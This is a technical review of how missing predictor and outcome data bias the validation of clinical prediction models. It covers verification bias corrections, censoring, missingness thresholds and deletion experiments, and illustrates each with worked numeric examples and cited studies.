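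A missing value can also mean different things in different groups. Suppose 400 patients with good access to care have no test because their doctors saw no need for one, and 20 of them (5%) die. Another 100 have no test because they couldn't get one, and 19 of them (19%) die. A model with a single missingness indicator gives all 500 patients a risk of 7.8%. Its calibration looks perfect because it predicts 39 deaths and 39 occur, but the predicted risk for patients with poor access is less than half their actual death rate. If the hospital records a measure of access, letting the indicator's weight vary with that measure would correct this.

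Published measurements of this effect are indirect. Acitores Cortina and colleagues, for instance, counted the patients that data filters removed from each racial group but did not test a model's accuracy. Nestor and colleagues found that their models generally carried over less well to future years in smaller demographic groups, but the small size of those groups could alone explain some of that result.

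*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) reports accuracy by the amount of missing data. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, meant to include the true one for a chosen share of patients. With a target of 90%, the standard method's sets included the true outcome for 90% of patients overall but only 82% in a group with few missing values, perhaps because doctors run more tests on people whose course is hard to predict. The groups reflect how much data was missing, which is at best a rough guide to access to care.

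Such differences are easy to overlook after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that clinicians often check models by hand, at irregular intervals and with average measures, which can mask a decline in particular groups. In the lactate example, if the share of missing results in the group with poor access rose from 60% to 90%, that group's sensitivity would fall from 0.25 to 0.06, but overall sensitivity would fall only from 0.51 to 0.47.

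## Missing outcomes and reference tests

All the calculations so far require researchers to know which patients had the outcome. Often they don't, because a patient moves away before follow-up ends or never has the biopsy that would show whether she has cancer. The model can still estimate her risk from her recorded predictors, but researchers have no outcome to compare the estimate with.

The outcome is unknown for every patient when a doctor uses the model, so the distinction between ideal and pragmatic performance doesn't apply to missing outcomes. Researchers want to know how well the model performs in everyone who would get a prediction, and they have to infer this from the patients whose outcomes they know.

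Loss to follow-up is one cause of missing outcomes. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, give the example of a model that uses hospital records to predict death within a year. If the records are not linked to a death register, they do not show whether a patient with no later visits is dead, healthy or under another hospital's care.

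Other outcomes are known only if a clinician ordered a test. In *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied laboratory values in a large American research programme. White blood cell counts, a routine measurement, were available for 96.3% of participants. C-reactive protein, which doctors usually order only when they suspect inflammation, was available for 26.2%. Researchers could test a model that predicts high C-reactive protein on only those participants.

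### Biopsies for some patients

In the best-studied case, only some patients undergo the reference test, the examination that settles whether a patient has the condition. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to have cancer, and 80 of those 200 have it. Another 20 of the 800 unflagged patients also have cancer. Doctors biopsy everyone the model flags and a random 10% of the rest.

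| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds no cancer | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 0 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 78 | 720 | 800 |

Among patients with a biopsy, sensitivity is 80/82 = 98% and specificity is 78/198 = 39%. In all 1,000 patients, sensitivity is 80/100 = 80% and specificity is 780/900 = 87%. The estimates differ because the study leaves out 18 of the 20 cancers the model missed and 702 of the 780 healthy patients it correctly left unflagged. Statisticians call this verification bias. If the model gives only two risks, one for flagged patients and one for the rest, its AUC is 0.68 among patients with a biopsy and 0.83 among all patients.

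Some studies count patients without a biopsy as healthy. In the example, this brings specificity back to 87% but leaves sensitivity at 98%. *Systematic effects of patient factors and scanner/protocol factors*, a study of an MRI marker for prostate cancer, counted low-risk men without a biopsy as free of significant cancer, then repeated the analysis in only the 1,392 men who had a biopsy. Comparing the two analyses can reveal a problem with specificity but not with sensitivity, because sensitivity depends only on the men with confirmed cancer, who are the same in both.

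### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. If the decision to biopsy depends only on whether the model flagged the patient, the biopsied patients in each row of the table are representative of that row. The share with cancer is therefore right in each row, at 40% and 2.5%, and researchers can apply it to the patients without a biopsy. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and p₁ and p₀ the shares with the disease among those who had the reference test. Then

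Sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Specificity = n₀(1 − p₀) / (n₀(1 − p₀) + n₁(1 − p₁))

In the example, n₁p₁ = 200 × 0.4 = 80 and n₀p₀ = 800 × 0.025 = 20. This gives the correct sensitivity, 80/100 = 80%, and the correct specificity, 780/(780 + 120) = 87%.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies this and other methods to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 (17.5%) went on to have the reference test, an invasive X-ray examination of the arteries.

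| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the reference test only | 0.975 | 0.144 |
| Begg and Greenes | 0.819 | 0.592 |
| Begg and Greenes, separately by age group | 0.840 | 0.591 |
| Multiple imputation of the disease status | 0.803 | 0.587 |
| Model in which testing may depend on the disease itself | 0.712 | 0.644 |

The middle three methods assume that the missing outcomes are MAR, and their estimates agree closely. The last method allows them to be MNAR and gives a noticeably lower sensitivity. The data can't show which assumption is right.

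The correction also depends on very few patients. Only 44 of the 1,265 people with a negative scan had the reference test. Five of those 44 had the disease, and each of the five represents about 29 people in the correction. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected sensitivity runs from 0.68 to 0.93. The uncorrected interval, 0.95 to 1.00, is much narrower and contains none of the corrected estimates.

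*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concludes that these methods are unreliable when a study has few false negatives, meaning patients with the disease whom the test misses. The biopsy example shows why. By chance, the 80 biopsies of unflagged patients will find no cancer about 12% of the time, which makes the corrected sensitivity 100%. About 13% of the time they will find four or more cancers, which makes the corrected sensitivity 67% or less. If doctors biopsy no unflagged patients, p₀ is unknown and the formula can't be used.

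Researchers can avoid some of this bias by choosing which patients to check. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) recommend reviewing the charts of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the others. In their simulations, ignoring the sampling overstated sensitivity by 0.129 and understated specificity by 0.381 on average. Weighting by the known sampling fractions reduced the errors to about 0.005 for sensitivity and almost zero for specificity.

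They also tried the design on an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence from hospital records, using patients whose charts they had reviewed in full. The true sensitivity for recurrence within three years was 0.63. Estimates from samples of 125 unflagged patients averaged 0.655, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. Random sampling removes nearly all the bias, but measuring sensitivity precisely still takes many reviews when the outcome is rare.

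### When symptoms also influence who has a biopsy

The correction fails if doctors also choose whom to biopsy based on something that is related to the disease but not recorded in the file. Suppose 50 of the 800 unflagged patients have pain, which the file doesn't record, and five of them have cancer. Of the 750 without pain, 15 have cancer. Doctors biopsy 30 of the patients with pain and 50 of those without, 80 in all as before, and find three cancers among those with pain and one among those without.

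The share with cancer among the biopsied unflagged patients is now 4/80 = 5%, twice the true share. The correction therefore gives 800 × 5% = 40 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 80/120 = 67% instead of the true 80%. If the file recorded pain, researchers could apply the correction separately to patients with and without pain. That would give 50 × 3/30 = 5 missed cancers among patients with pain and 750 × 1/50 = 15 among the rest, for the correct total of 20.

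Tang and colleagues found that even a weak dependence of chart review on the outcome lowered estimates of sensitivity and made confidence intervals miss the true value more often. This happened when patients with the outcome had 1.2 times the odds of a chart review compared with other patients in the same risk group.

### Correcting the AUC and calibration

As in complete-case analysis, calibration stays correct if only the predictors affect which patients have a known outcome, and the AUC stays correct if only the outcome itself affects this.

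Corbin and colleagues showed both effects with 10,000 simulated patients and a perfectly calibrated model whose AUC was 0.84. When outcomes were known mainly for patients with risks near 50%, who are hard to classify, the AUC was 0.68. When they were known mainly for clear-cut cases, it was 0.91. Calibration was unaffected in both cases. The AUC stayed at 0.84 when outcome data were missing for half of the patients who had the outcome, but the model appeared to overestimate risk. When the data were missing for half of those who did not have it, the AUC was again 0.84, but the model appeared to underestimate risk.

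Weighting works as it does for missing predictors. In the original biopsy example, each biopsied patient counts once if the model flagged her and ten times if it didn't, so the two missed cancers count as 20. The same weights can go into the AUC, the Brier score and the logistic model that gives the calibration intercept and slope.

Another approach is to impute the outcome. Researchers fit a model for the outcome to patients who had the reference test, and use it to calculate a probability mᵢ of having the disease for each of the others. They should then either use mᵢ to draw each missing outcome at random or count each patient as a fraction mᵢ of a case. Filling in the more likely outcome would count all 720 unflagged patients without a biopsy as healthy and return sensitivity to 98%. Researchers also should not use the risks from the model under test as the mᵢ, because that model would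 then look well calibrated whether or not it was.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It replaces each patient's outcome Yᵢ with

aᵢ = mᵢ + Rᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ) / πᵢ

where πᵢ is the estimated chance that the outcome is known. If the outcome is missing, Rᵢ is 0 and aᵢ is just mᵢ. Sensitivity is the sum of aᵢ over flagged patients divided by the sum over all patients. For the AUC, each pair of patients i and j gets the weight aᵢ(1 − aⱼ).

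The method gives the correct estimate if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. Suppose a researcher wrongly assumes that 1% of unflagged patients have cancer but uses the correct weight of 10. The estimated number of missed cancers is 800 × 0.01 + 10 × (2 − 80 × 0.01) = 8 + 12 = 20, which is correct. With the correct share of 2.5% but a wrong weight of 5, the estimate is still 800 × 0.025 + 5 × (2 − 80 × 0.025) = 20 + 0 = 20. With both the wrong share and the wrong weight, the estimate is 8 + 5 × 1.2 = 14, and the estimated sensitivity is 85%.

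*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) proves this property for sensitivity and AUC when researchers carry results over to a new target population. Double robustness protects only against errors in using the recorded data. Weighting, imputation and doubly robust estimation all give 67% in the example with unrecorded pain.

### Doctors who know more than the model

Unrecorded information can reverse a model's ranking. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients with blocked heart arteries. Only patients whom doctors send for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the arteries, get a definite answer.

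The researchers trained three models on catheterised emergency patients at an American hospital to predict who would need a stent or bypass. The models' AUCs were 0.74 to 0.77 in catheterised patients. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits without catheterisation or a stress test. The original outcome was unknown for these visits, so they used major cardiac events within 30 days instead. The AUCs were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

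They explain this using patients with a normal ECG, whom doctors catheterise only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterised patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with a high risk of disease, and a model given only the ECG learns this link. The link does not hold for patients without alarming signs.

Part of the drop could come from the change of outcome, since cardiac events also have other causes. But the events could still be predicted from an ECG, and the failure depended on what the model was trained to detect. In the same untested patients, models that the researchers trained at a Chinese hospital to detect a fully blocked artery, which tends to show on an ECG, predicted the same events with an AUC of 0.71. A model for unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, reached only 0.31.

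In the simulation, weights prevented the reversal when they were based on everything that had influenced testing, but not when they were based only on the model's input. Hospitals seldom have a record of everything that influenced testing.

### Censored follow-up

In a study of a model that predicts whether an event will happen within five years, some patients will leave early without having had the event. Their outcomes are censored, meaning researchers know only that the event had not happened by the time the patient left.

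Suppose 1,000 patients enter a two-year study. In the first year 100 die, and then 300 of the 900 survivors move away for reasons unrelated to their health. In the second year 60 of the remaining 600 die. The risk of death is 10% in each year, so the two-year risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Dropping the 300 gives 160/700 = 23%, which is too high because it excludes only people who were alive when last seen. Counting them as survivors gives 160/1,000 = 16%. A model that correctly predicts 19% would appear to underestimate the risk with the first method and overestimate it with the second.

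Weighting corrects this too. Two-thirds of the first-year survivors stayed, so each patient observed in the second year counts as 1.5. The number of deaths is then 100 + 1.5 × 60 = 190, or 19%. The Brier score at time t can be weighted similarly. Let G(u) be the chance that a patient is still under observation at time u. A patient who has the event at time u ≤ t contributes (1 − p)²/G(u), one still event-free at t contributes p²/G(t), and one who left earlier contributes nothing directly. The score is the total divided by the number of patients. The AUC at time t compares patients who had the event by then with those who had not, using the same weights.

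These weights assume that leaving is unrelated to risk, or related to it only through recorded variables used to calculate G. If people leave because they are getting sicker, the corrected risk is still too low. A patient who dies from another cause can no longer have the event, so treating her as if she had left overestimates the risk.

How a study handles incomplete follow-up can substantially change its outcome rate. Tang and colleagues' breast cancer study counted every recurrence within five years, but counted a patient as free of recurrence only if her chart covered all five. That left 1,649 of 3,336 patients, 9.5% of whom had a recurrence. If the excluded patients were counted as free of recurrence, the rate would be 4.7%. Excluding these patients did not undermine the study's comparison of sampling designs, but neither percentage would be a safe benchmark for a model's calibration.

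### Outcomes that the model changes

Once doctors use a model, it can affect which outcomes are observed. Corbin and colleagues simulated this with models that identify blood tests whose results are so predictable that doctors needn't order them. If doctors follow the advice, only the harder-to-predict tests have results that can be used to monitor the model. The AUC among these tests was up to 20% below the true AUC, enough for a hospital to abandon a model that was working. Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of the alerts, say 5%, and counting each resulting test 20 times. In the simulation, this recovered the true AUC.

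Treatment can also make a model look less accurate by preventing the outcomes it predicted, and more effective treatment makes this distortion larger. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to have a stroke. Without treatment, 80 of them would have one, as would 20 of the other 800. Doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent half of those 80 strokes. The records then contain only 40 strokes among flagged patients, so sensitivity appears to be 40/60 = 67% instead of 80%, and the model seems to predict twice as many strokes in this group as occur.

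When treatment prevents a stroke, the records correctly show no stroke, so the outcome is not missing in the way that the result of an unordered blood test is. Every patient's outcome is recorded (R = 1), so weighting for missing outcomes does not change the estimates. But the records give the risk with treatment, and a doctor deciding whom to treat needs the risk without it.

Withholding alerts at random would show patients' risk without treatment, provided that doctors didn't treat them anyway. Withholding an alert about an unnecessary blood test is easy to defend, but withholding a stroke warning is hard to defend. Testing the model silently, before doctors can act on its predictions, avoids treatment that the model triggers but not treatment that doctors would have given without it.

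A treatment decision can make the outcome unknowable. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates forecasts of neurological recovery using standard measures for patients whose outcome is certain and, for the rest, experts' judgements of what would have happened. Those judgements are imperfect and could reflect the same pessimism that led to the original decision.

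### How evaluations of medical AI handle incomplete verification

In cancer screening, results can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British women. Women normally have a biopsy only if radiologists see something suspicious, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months.

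| Cancers | Number | Share the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Found between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| Found at the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The AI's sensitivity is 0.913 when only the cancers that radiologists found at the time are counted, and 0.541 when cancers found during the full follow-up are included. Specificity hardly changes. The lower figure is better for comparing the AI with the first radiologist, whose sensitivity was 0.437, because it includes cancers that the radiologists missed. But it probably understates how well the AI finds visible tumours, since some of the later cancers may have been undetectable or absent at the first screening.

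Long follow-up also leaves some outcomes missing. In one study, the researchers replaced most women who had no later screening with similar women who did. They acknowledge that this may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly.

In tuberculosis screening, a model's reported accuracy can depend on what researchers assume about people they did not test. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, used AI to read chest X-rays of 52,835 people in Uganda. The software gave 83% of them a score below 0.1, and the researchers did not ask these people for sputum, so they could not use the Begg and Greenes correction. Instead they assumed that 0.1% of this group would have tested positive, based on a Ugandan study that had tested everyone. This gave an AUC of 0.92 and a sensitivity of 79% at the manufacturer's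 threshold. Assuming 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, added fewer than 90 hypothetical cases but lowered the AUC to 0.83 and the sensitivity to 66%.

Sung and colleagues published both results, so readers can see how much the findings depend on the assumption. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, a South African evaluation, instead left out people who had no symptoms and a clear X-ray. This avoids guessing, but it removes many of the people who are easiest to classify. Sung and colleagues report higher accuracy, especially specificity, than earlier studies with such restrictions.

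Prostate studies face the same problem. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, 46% of patients had no biopsy, and doctors took targeted samples only from areas that a radiologist had marked. The researchers therefore emphasise the comparison between AI and radiologists over the absolute figures. That comparison is also biased, because doctors may never sample a cancer that only the AI detects, in which case the detection counts as a false positive. A 2026 review of AI for thyroid nodules, *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, found that incomplete verification was the most common source of bias, because pathologists could generally confirm the diagnosis only in nodules that surgeons had removed.

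Some studies use a weaker reference test for patients who seem healthy. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this tends to overstate sensitivity and specificity. Giving everyone the same test does not help if that test misses many cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with a tuberculosis patient. A single routine sputum sample identified only 7 of the 23 people who already had the disease, and additional samples found the rest. More than 30% of those with a high AI score and a negative routine sample turned out to have tuberculosis on fuller testing or during follow-up. A study that relied on the routine sample would have counted these people as false positives.

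## The missingness rate and experiments that delete data on purpose

Researchers often judge how serious missing data are by how much is missing. Many treat 5% as harmless and 20% as a threat. In the lactate example, losing 12.5% of patients did more harm than losing half of them at random, which is a reason to doubt such rules. But the amount does matter for a given missingness mechanism and handling method, and researchers can calculate its effect for a simple model.

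### The rate per predictor and the share of incomplete patients

The missingness rate is the share of values missing in one predictor. The share of incomplete patients, meaning those missing at least one value, can be far higher. In the earlier example, ten predictors were each missing 5% of their values independently, and 40% of patients were incomplete. At the same missingness rate, 5% of patients would be incomplete if the same people lacked all ten values, and 50% if nobody lacked more than one.

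Missing values in real data tend to cluster in the same people. *The Influence of Missing Data Handling Methods on CES-D Analysis* examines a ten-question depression scale in a Chinese survey of older people. About 10% of answers to each question were missing. If answers had been missing independently of one another, 65% of respondents would have had at least one missing answer. Only 19% did, largely because 9% of respondents answered none of the questions.

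A threshold therefore means little unless researchers say which of the two numbers it refers to. *Reporting and handling of missing data in predictive research*, a review of models for undiagnosed diabetes, uses the share of patients with any missing value. It accepts simple methods up to 5% and calls multiple imputation imperative from 15%. Other researchers apply the 5% threshold to each predictor separately. If ten predictors are each missing independently in 5% of patients, all ten meet that threshold, but about 40% of patients have at least one missing value, which is well above the review's limits.

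### How the rate enters the error

Suppose the outcome follows a linear model with two predictors,

Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + e

where e is noise with variance s². X₂ is on file for everyone, but X₁ is missing completely at random (MCAR) for a fraction p of patients. The software replaces a missing X₁ with its conditional mean, the average X₁ of patients with the same X₂, and then applies the true weights.

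For a patient with both values, the prediction is wrong only by e, so the expected squared error is s². For a patient without X₁, the prediction is also wrong by b₁ times the distance between the true X₁ and the value filled in. The noise is unrelated to that distance, so the two squared errors add up to s² + b₁² Var(X₁ | X₂), where Var(X₁ | X₂) is the variance of X₁ that remains when X₂ is known. Averaging over all patients gives

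expected squared error = s² + p × b₁² × Var(X₁ | X₂)

The error rises linearly with the missingness rate, and the slope depends on how much the predictor matters and how well the other predictor can replace it. If s², b₁ and Var(X₁) are all 1 and 30% of X₁ is missing, the error is 1.30 when the predictors are unrelated. When they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.75, the remaining variance of X₁ given X₂ is 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, and the error is only 1.13. Filling in the overall average of X₁ ignores X₂, so the error returns to 1.30.

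Earlier results roughly fit this pattern. In the simulation by Wood and colleagues, the squared error of the separate models rose about as much from 30% to 60% missing as from 0% to 30%, although the mechanisms differed. In the lactate example, sensitivity also falls in a straight line when results go missing at random and the hospital fills in the average.

The table shows the formula's results at the two common thresholds. The last column gives the rate at which the error is 5% above its complete-data value of 1.

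| Weight b₁ and correlation with X₂ | Error, 5% missing | Error, 20% missing | Rate that adds 5% to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, correlation 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 46% |
| 1, correlation 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 11% |
| 1, unrelated | 1.05 | 1.20 | 5% |
| 2, unrelated | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.25% |

Deleting 5% of the strongest predictor's values lowers performance as much as deleting 20% of the values of a predictor with half its weight. Deleting 20% of the weakest predictor's values hardly changes performance. No single missingness threshold suits all four predictors, even though the data are missing completely at random (MCAR) in every row and the software handles missing values in the same way.

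When several predictors have missing values, accuracy also depends on whether the same patients lack them, and it can fall further even when fewer patients are incomplete. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are both 1, the correlation is 0.75, and each predictor is missing for 20% of patients. If these are different patients, 40% of patients are incomplete, but the software can estimate each missing value from the other predictor, and the error is 1.18. If the same patients lack both values, only 20% are incomplete, but the software has neither predictor to estimate from, and the error is 1.70.

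### Where the thresholds come from

The 5% and 20% figures began as a rule about patients who drop out of randomised trials. Schulz and Grimes (2002) describe this "five-and-20 rule" in a Lancet article and credit it to a 1997 textbook on evidence-based medicine. The rule says that losing fewer than 5% of participants probably causes little bias, while losing more than 20% may seriously threaten a trial's validity. The argument for 20% was that few trials' conclusions would hold in worst-case calculations if losses were larger.

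Schulz and Grimes warn that the rule oversimplifies when the outcome is rare. They also mention another rule, that losses should not exceed the outcome rate. For example, if 20% of participants leave and 5% of those who stay have the outcome, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on how many of those who left had it.

That reasoning applies to missing outcomes. It does not carry over to a predictor, which software can often estimate from the patient's other values.

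Statisticians have proposed other limits. Dong and Peng (2013), in *Principled missing data methods for researchers*, attribute a limit of 5% to Schafer, who called smaller amounts inconsequential, and one of 10% to Bennett. They say the literature has no established cut-off. Jakobsen, Gluud and colleagues (2017), in *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data*, accept complete-case analysis of a trial with less than about 5% of its data missing, but only if it is implausible that certain kinds of patient, such as the very sick, dropped out of one treatment group. Above 40%, they would usually treat a trial's results only as a source of hypotheses.

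In *The proportion of missing data should not be used to guide decisions*, Madley-Dowd, Hughes and colleagues (2019) found only limited evidence for these cut-offs. They also noted that people use the 5% cut-off in opposite ways. Schafer treated it as the level below which multiple imputation brings little benefit, while an online tutorial gives it as the most missing data a large data set should have.

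The numbers have nevertheless spread to prediction research. The plan for *BiomarCaRE*, a European project on biomarkers in 300,000 people, describes excluding variables with more than 20% missing as a common strategy and says substantial bias is unlikely when less than 5% is missing. Its researchers intended to decide case by case, considering why values were missing.

*Development and multicenter validation of a machine learning model*, a study of cardiac arrest after surgery in elderly patients, used complete-case analysis for predictors with under 5% missing, used multiple imputation for those with 5% to 15%, and dropped those with over 30%. The description gives no method for predictors with 15% to 30% missing. Because the 5% limit applies to each predictor separately, complete-case analysis can still remove many patients. If ten predictors each had independent gaps of 4%, all would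 qualify, and the analysis would remove 34% of patients.

Dropping a predictor because of its missingness rate can also waste information. By the formula above, if a predictor has b₁ = 1, is unrelated to the others and is missing 40% of its values, the missing values add 0.40 to the error, while leaving the predictor out of the model adds 1. A hospital may still have good reasons to leave it out, such as the cost of the test, but the missingness rate alone isn't a good reason.

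### How deletion experiments work

When a dataset has missing values, nobody knows how well the model would have performed on the complete data. Researchers can instead start with complete data, delete some of the values and see how much the model's measured performance changes. Such an experiment has five steps.

1. Calculate the model's performance on the complete data.
2. Choose the observation patterns, meaning which predictors go missing together and how often.
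3. Choose a rule for the chance that a value stays on file, usually a logistic formula such as logit P(R = 1) = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + cY.
4. Adjust the intercept a until the rule deletes the intended share of values.
5. Delete values at random with those probabilities, apply the method under test, and compare the result with step 1. Repeat many times.

The slopes in the formula determine the mechanism. If all of them are 0, the data are MCAR. If X₁ is the predictor with missing values and b₁ isn't 0, the data are missing not at random (MNAR). Without the fourth step, changing the slopes also changes the missingness rate.

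An experimenter could delete lactate results from the 1,000 emergency patients, 300 of whom have high lactate, using the rule logit P(R = 1) = a + b × lactate, where R = 1 means the result is kept and lactate is coded as 1 for high and 0 for low. With a = 0 and b = 0, half of the results go missing. Raising b to 2 without changing a makes high results more likely to be kept and lowers the missingness rate to 39%. The two runs then differ in both rate and mechanism, so the experimenter can't tell which one caused a change in performance. Lowering a to −0.55 while keeping b at 2 restores the rate to 50%.

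The table shows the sensitivity and specificity in complete cases when the experimenter varies the two separately.

| Missingness rate | b = 0 (MCAR) | b = 2 (MNAR) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 and 0.78 | 0.66 and 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.63 and 0.78 | 0.79 and 0.61 |

In the MCAR column, the missingness rate affects only precision, but in the MNAR column it has a large effect. An experiment that varied only the rate under MCAR would wrongly suggest that complete-case analysis is safe even with half of the results missing, and one that varied only b at a rate of 10% would suggest that the mechanism hardly matters.

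In experiments on regression coefficients, bias also depends on the missingness mechanism. Kristman, Manno and Cote (2004), in *Loss to follow-up in cohort studies*, simulated cohorts of 500 people and removed 5% to 60% of them. They found no important bias in the odds ratio when the losses were MCAR or missing at random (MAR), but serious bias when the losses were MNAR, even when few people were lost.

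Madley-Dowd and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and deleted the outcomes of 1% to 90% of them. In their MAR scenarios, the chance that an outcome was missing depended on the predictor of interest and on another recorded variable, Z₁. Complete-case analysis was biased, generally more so when more outcomes were missing. Multiple imputation without Z₁ did almost nothing to reduce this bias, even with only 5% missing. Multiple imputation with Z₁ removed about 96% or more of the bias, even with 90% missing. When the data were MAR, the choice of variables in the imputation model mattered far more than the missingness rate.

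Lee and Carlin (2012) concluded from results like these, in *Recovery of information from multiple imputation*, that there is no general rule for when multiple imputation will help. Whether it helps depends on which variable has missing values and how strongly the variables are related.

### What random deletion leaves out

Many experiments delete values purely at random because this requires no assumptions about doctors or patients. The results apply only to missing values that arise in the same way.

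In the earlier linear model, with s² = b₁ = Var(X₁) = 1 and unrelated, normally distributed predictors, the highest 30% of X₁ values could be missing because a device can't record readings above a certain limit. If the software fills in the average of the recorded values, the squared error is 1.90. If the model instead uses the outcomes of patients without a reading to learn a separate average for that group, the error is 1.08. Deleting 30% of X₁ at random would give 1.30 for both methods, which understates the first error, overstates the second, and hides the difference between them.

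Random deletion also makes the values-only and pattern-aware risks equal, which Catoire and colleagues call non-informative missingness for the outcome. An experiment that deletes data at random therefore can't show how much a model's performance gains from informative missingness, or how much it would drop if a hospital changed how it records data.

An experimenter can create MNAR gaps deliberately because she knows the values she deletes. But she can't estimate from real data how large b should be, because that depends on the values that are missing. The best she can do is try a range of values of b and report the value at which the conclusion changes.

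The strength of the MNAR mechanism matters when interpreting claims that MAR and MNAR give similar results. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in a simulation with ten predictors. Under MAR, the chance that one predictor was missing depended equally on the other nine. Under MNAR, it also depended on the predictor's own value. That value was only one of ten influences, so this was a mild form of MNAR, as in the simulation by Tsvetanova and colleagues.

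Copying gaps from real records can lose the mechanism that caused them, even though it looks more realistic. In an example based on a Boston intensive care database, Martin and colleagues generated a complete set of artificial patients and a second set with gaps like those in the database. They then deleted each value in the first set if the corresponding value was missing in the second. This preserves the tendency of certain tests to go missing together. But if the two sets were generated independently, as the description suggests, each patient's gaps are unrelated to that patient's values. The deleted values are then MCAR, whatever the mechanism in the hospital was.

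Wood and colleagues preserved more of the missingness mechanism by modelling their deletions on a real pattern of missing data, but the probability that a score was deleted still did not depend on the score itself.

The starting data limits every such experiment. Rusanov and colleagues found that patients with complete records are often sicker than the rest, so a comparison that starts from complete records measures the effect of deleting data in an already selected group.

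### Deletion experiments on prediction models

Ma, Altman and Collins deleted data to test how missing values affect the validation of QRISK2. Their abstract appears in a collection of conference abstracts, *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues, 2017). They drew samples with 10 to 1,000 cardiovascular events from a large database of general practice records and imposed five levels of MAR missingness, from 5% to 75%. They compared complete-case analysis with three versions of multiple imputation by percentage bias in discrimination measures and by calibration plots.

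When little data was missing, the methods hardly differed. As the amount of missing data grew, multiple imputation gave less biased estimates than complete-case analysis at every sample size.

This supports using multiple imputation to estimate QRISK2's ideal performance if the data are MAR. The experiment did not include MNAR data. The abstract gives no figures for the bias, so readers can't tell at what missingness rate the difference becomes important, and it doesn't specify whether 75% refers to each predictor or to patients. The results also don't describe the performance of the QRISK calculator, which replaces missing values with averages.

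*Imputation for prediction* tests whether more accurate imputation leads to better predictions, using 19 data sets that are not specific to medicine. More accurate imputation had only a minor effect with powerful models and real outcomes. It mattered much more when the researchers generated the outcomes from a linear formula. Simulations with artificial linear outcomes can therefore exaggerate how much a hospital would gain from a better imputation method, and the same caution applies to the error formula above.

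The same study found that missingness indicators improved predictions even when the data were MCAR. The indicators can't have carried information about the outcome, so they probably helped the models distinguish real values from filled-in ones and give the filled-in ones less weight.

Researchers can also delete findings from written cases before giving them to a language model, but a finding is harder to remove from text than from a table. If the experimenter removes a high lactate result but leaves the sentence "started on fluids for suspected sepsis", the model can still guess at the result. A case that omits the test also differs from one that records it as not done, so an experiment should include both versions. Removing findings at random has the same limitation as in a table, because real notes tend to be short for reasons related to the patient's health.

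### How many patients a study needs

Gaps also reduce the information available for fitting a model. Researchers planning a new model often calculate the sample size from formulas that assume complete data. One of them is

N = k / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

where k is the number of weights to estimate, S is the calibration slope the researchers want to expect in new patients, and R² is a measure of how much of the variation in the outcome the model will explain. With k = 10, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.095, N is about 897.

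Martin and colleagues tested whether 897 patients are enough to develop a prediction model when some predictors have missing values. They simulated an outcome that affected 20% of patients and made predictor values missing for 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% of patients. They developed models on 897 to 1,794 patients and tested them on 500,000, in 240 scenarios with 100 development data sets each.

With complete data, the median calibration slope was close to the target of 0.9. It fell below 0.9 as the share of patients with missing values grew, and the drop was largest with complete-case analysis. The slope was lower still when the test patients also had missing values. It was between 0.9 and 1.1 in 53% of individual data sets when the data were complete, but in less than 40% when 40% to 60% of patients had missing values.

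The number of extra patients needed depended on the aim. With 40% incomplete data, a sample 25% larger was enough for most imputation methods to lose no more discrimination than with complete data. With 60% incomplete data, multiple imputation needed twice the original number of patients, the largest increase tested, to produce a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1 as often as complete data did.

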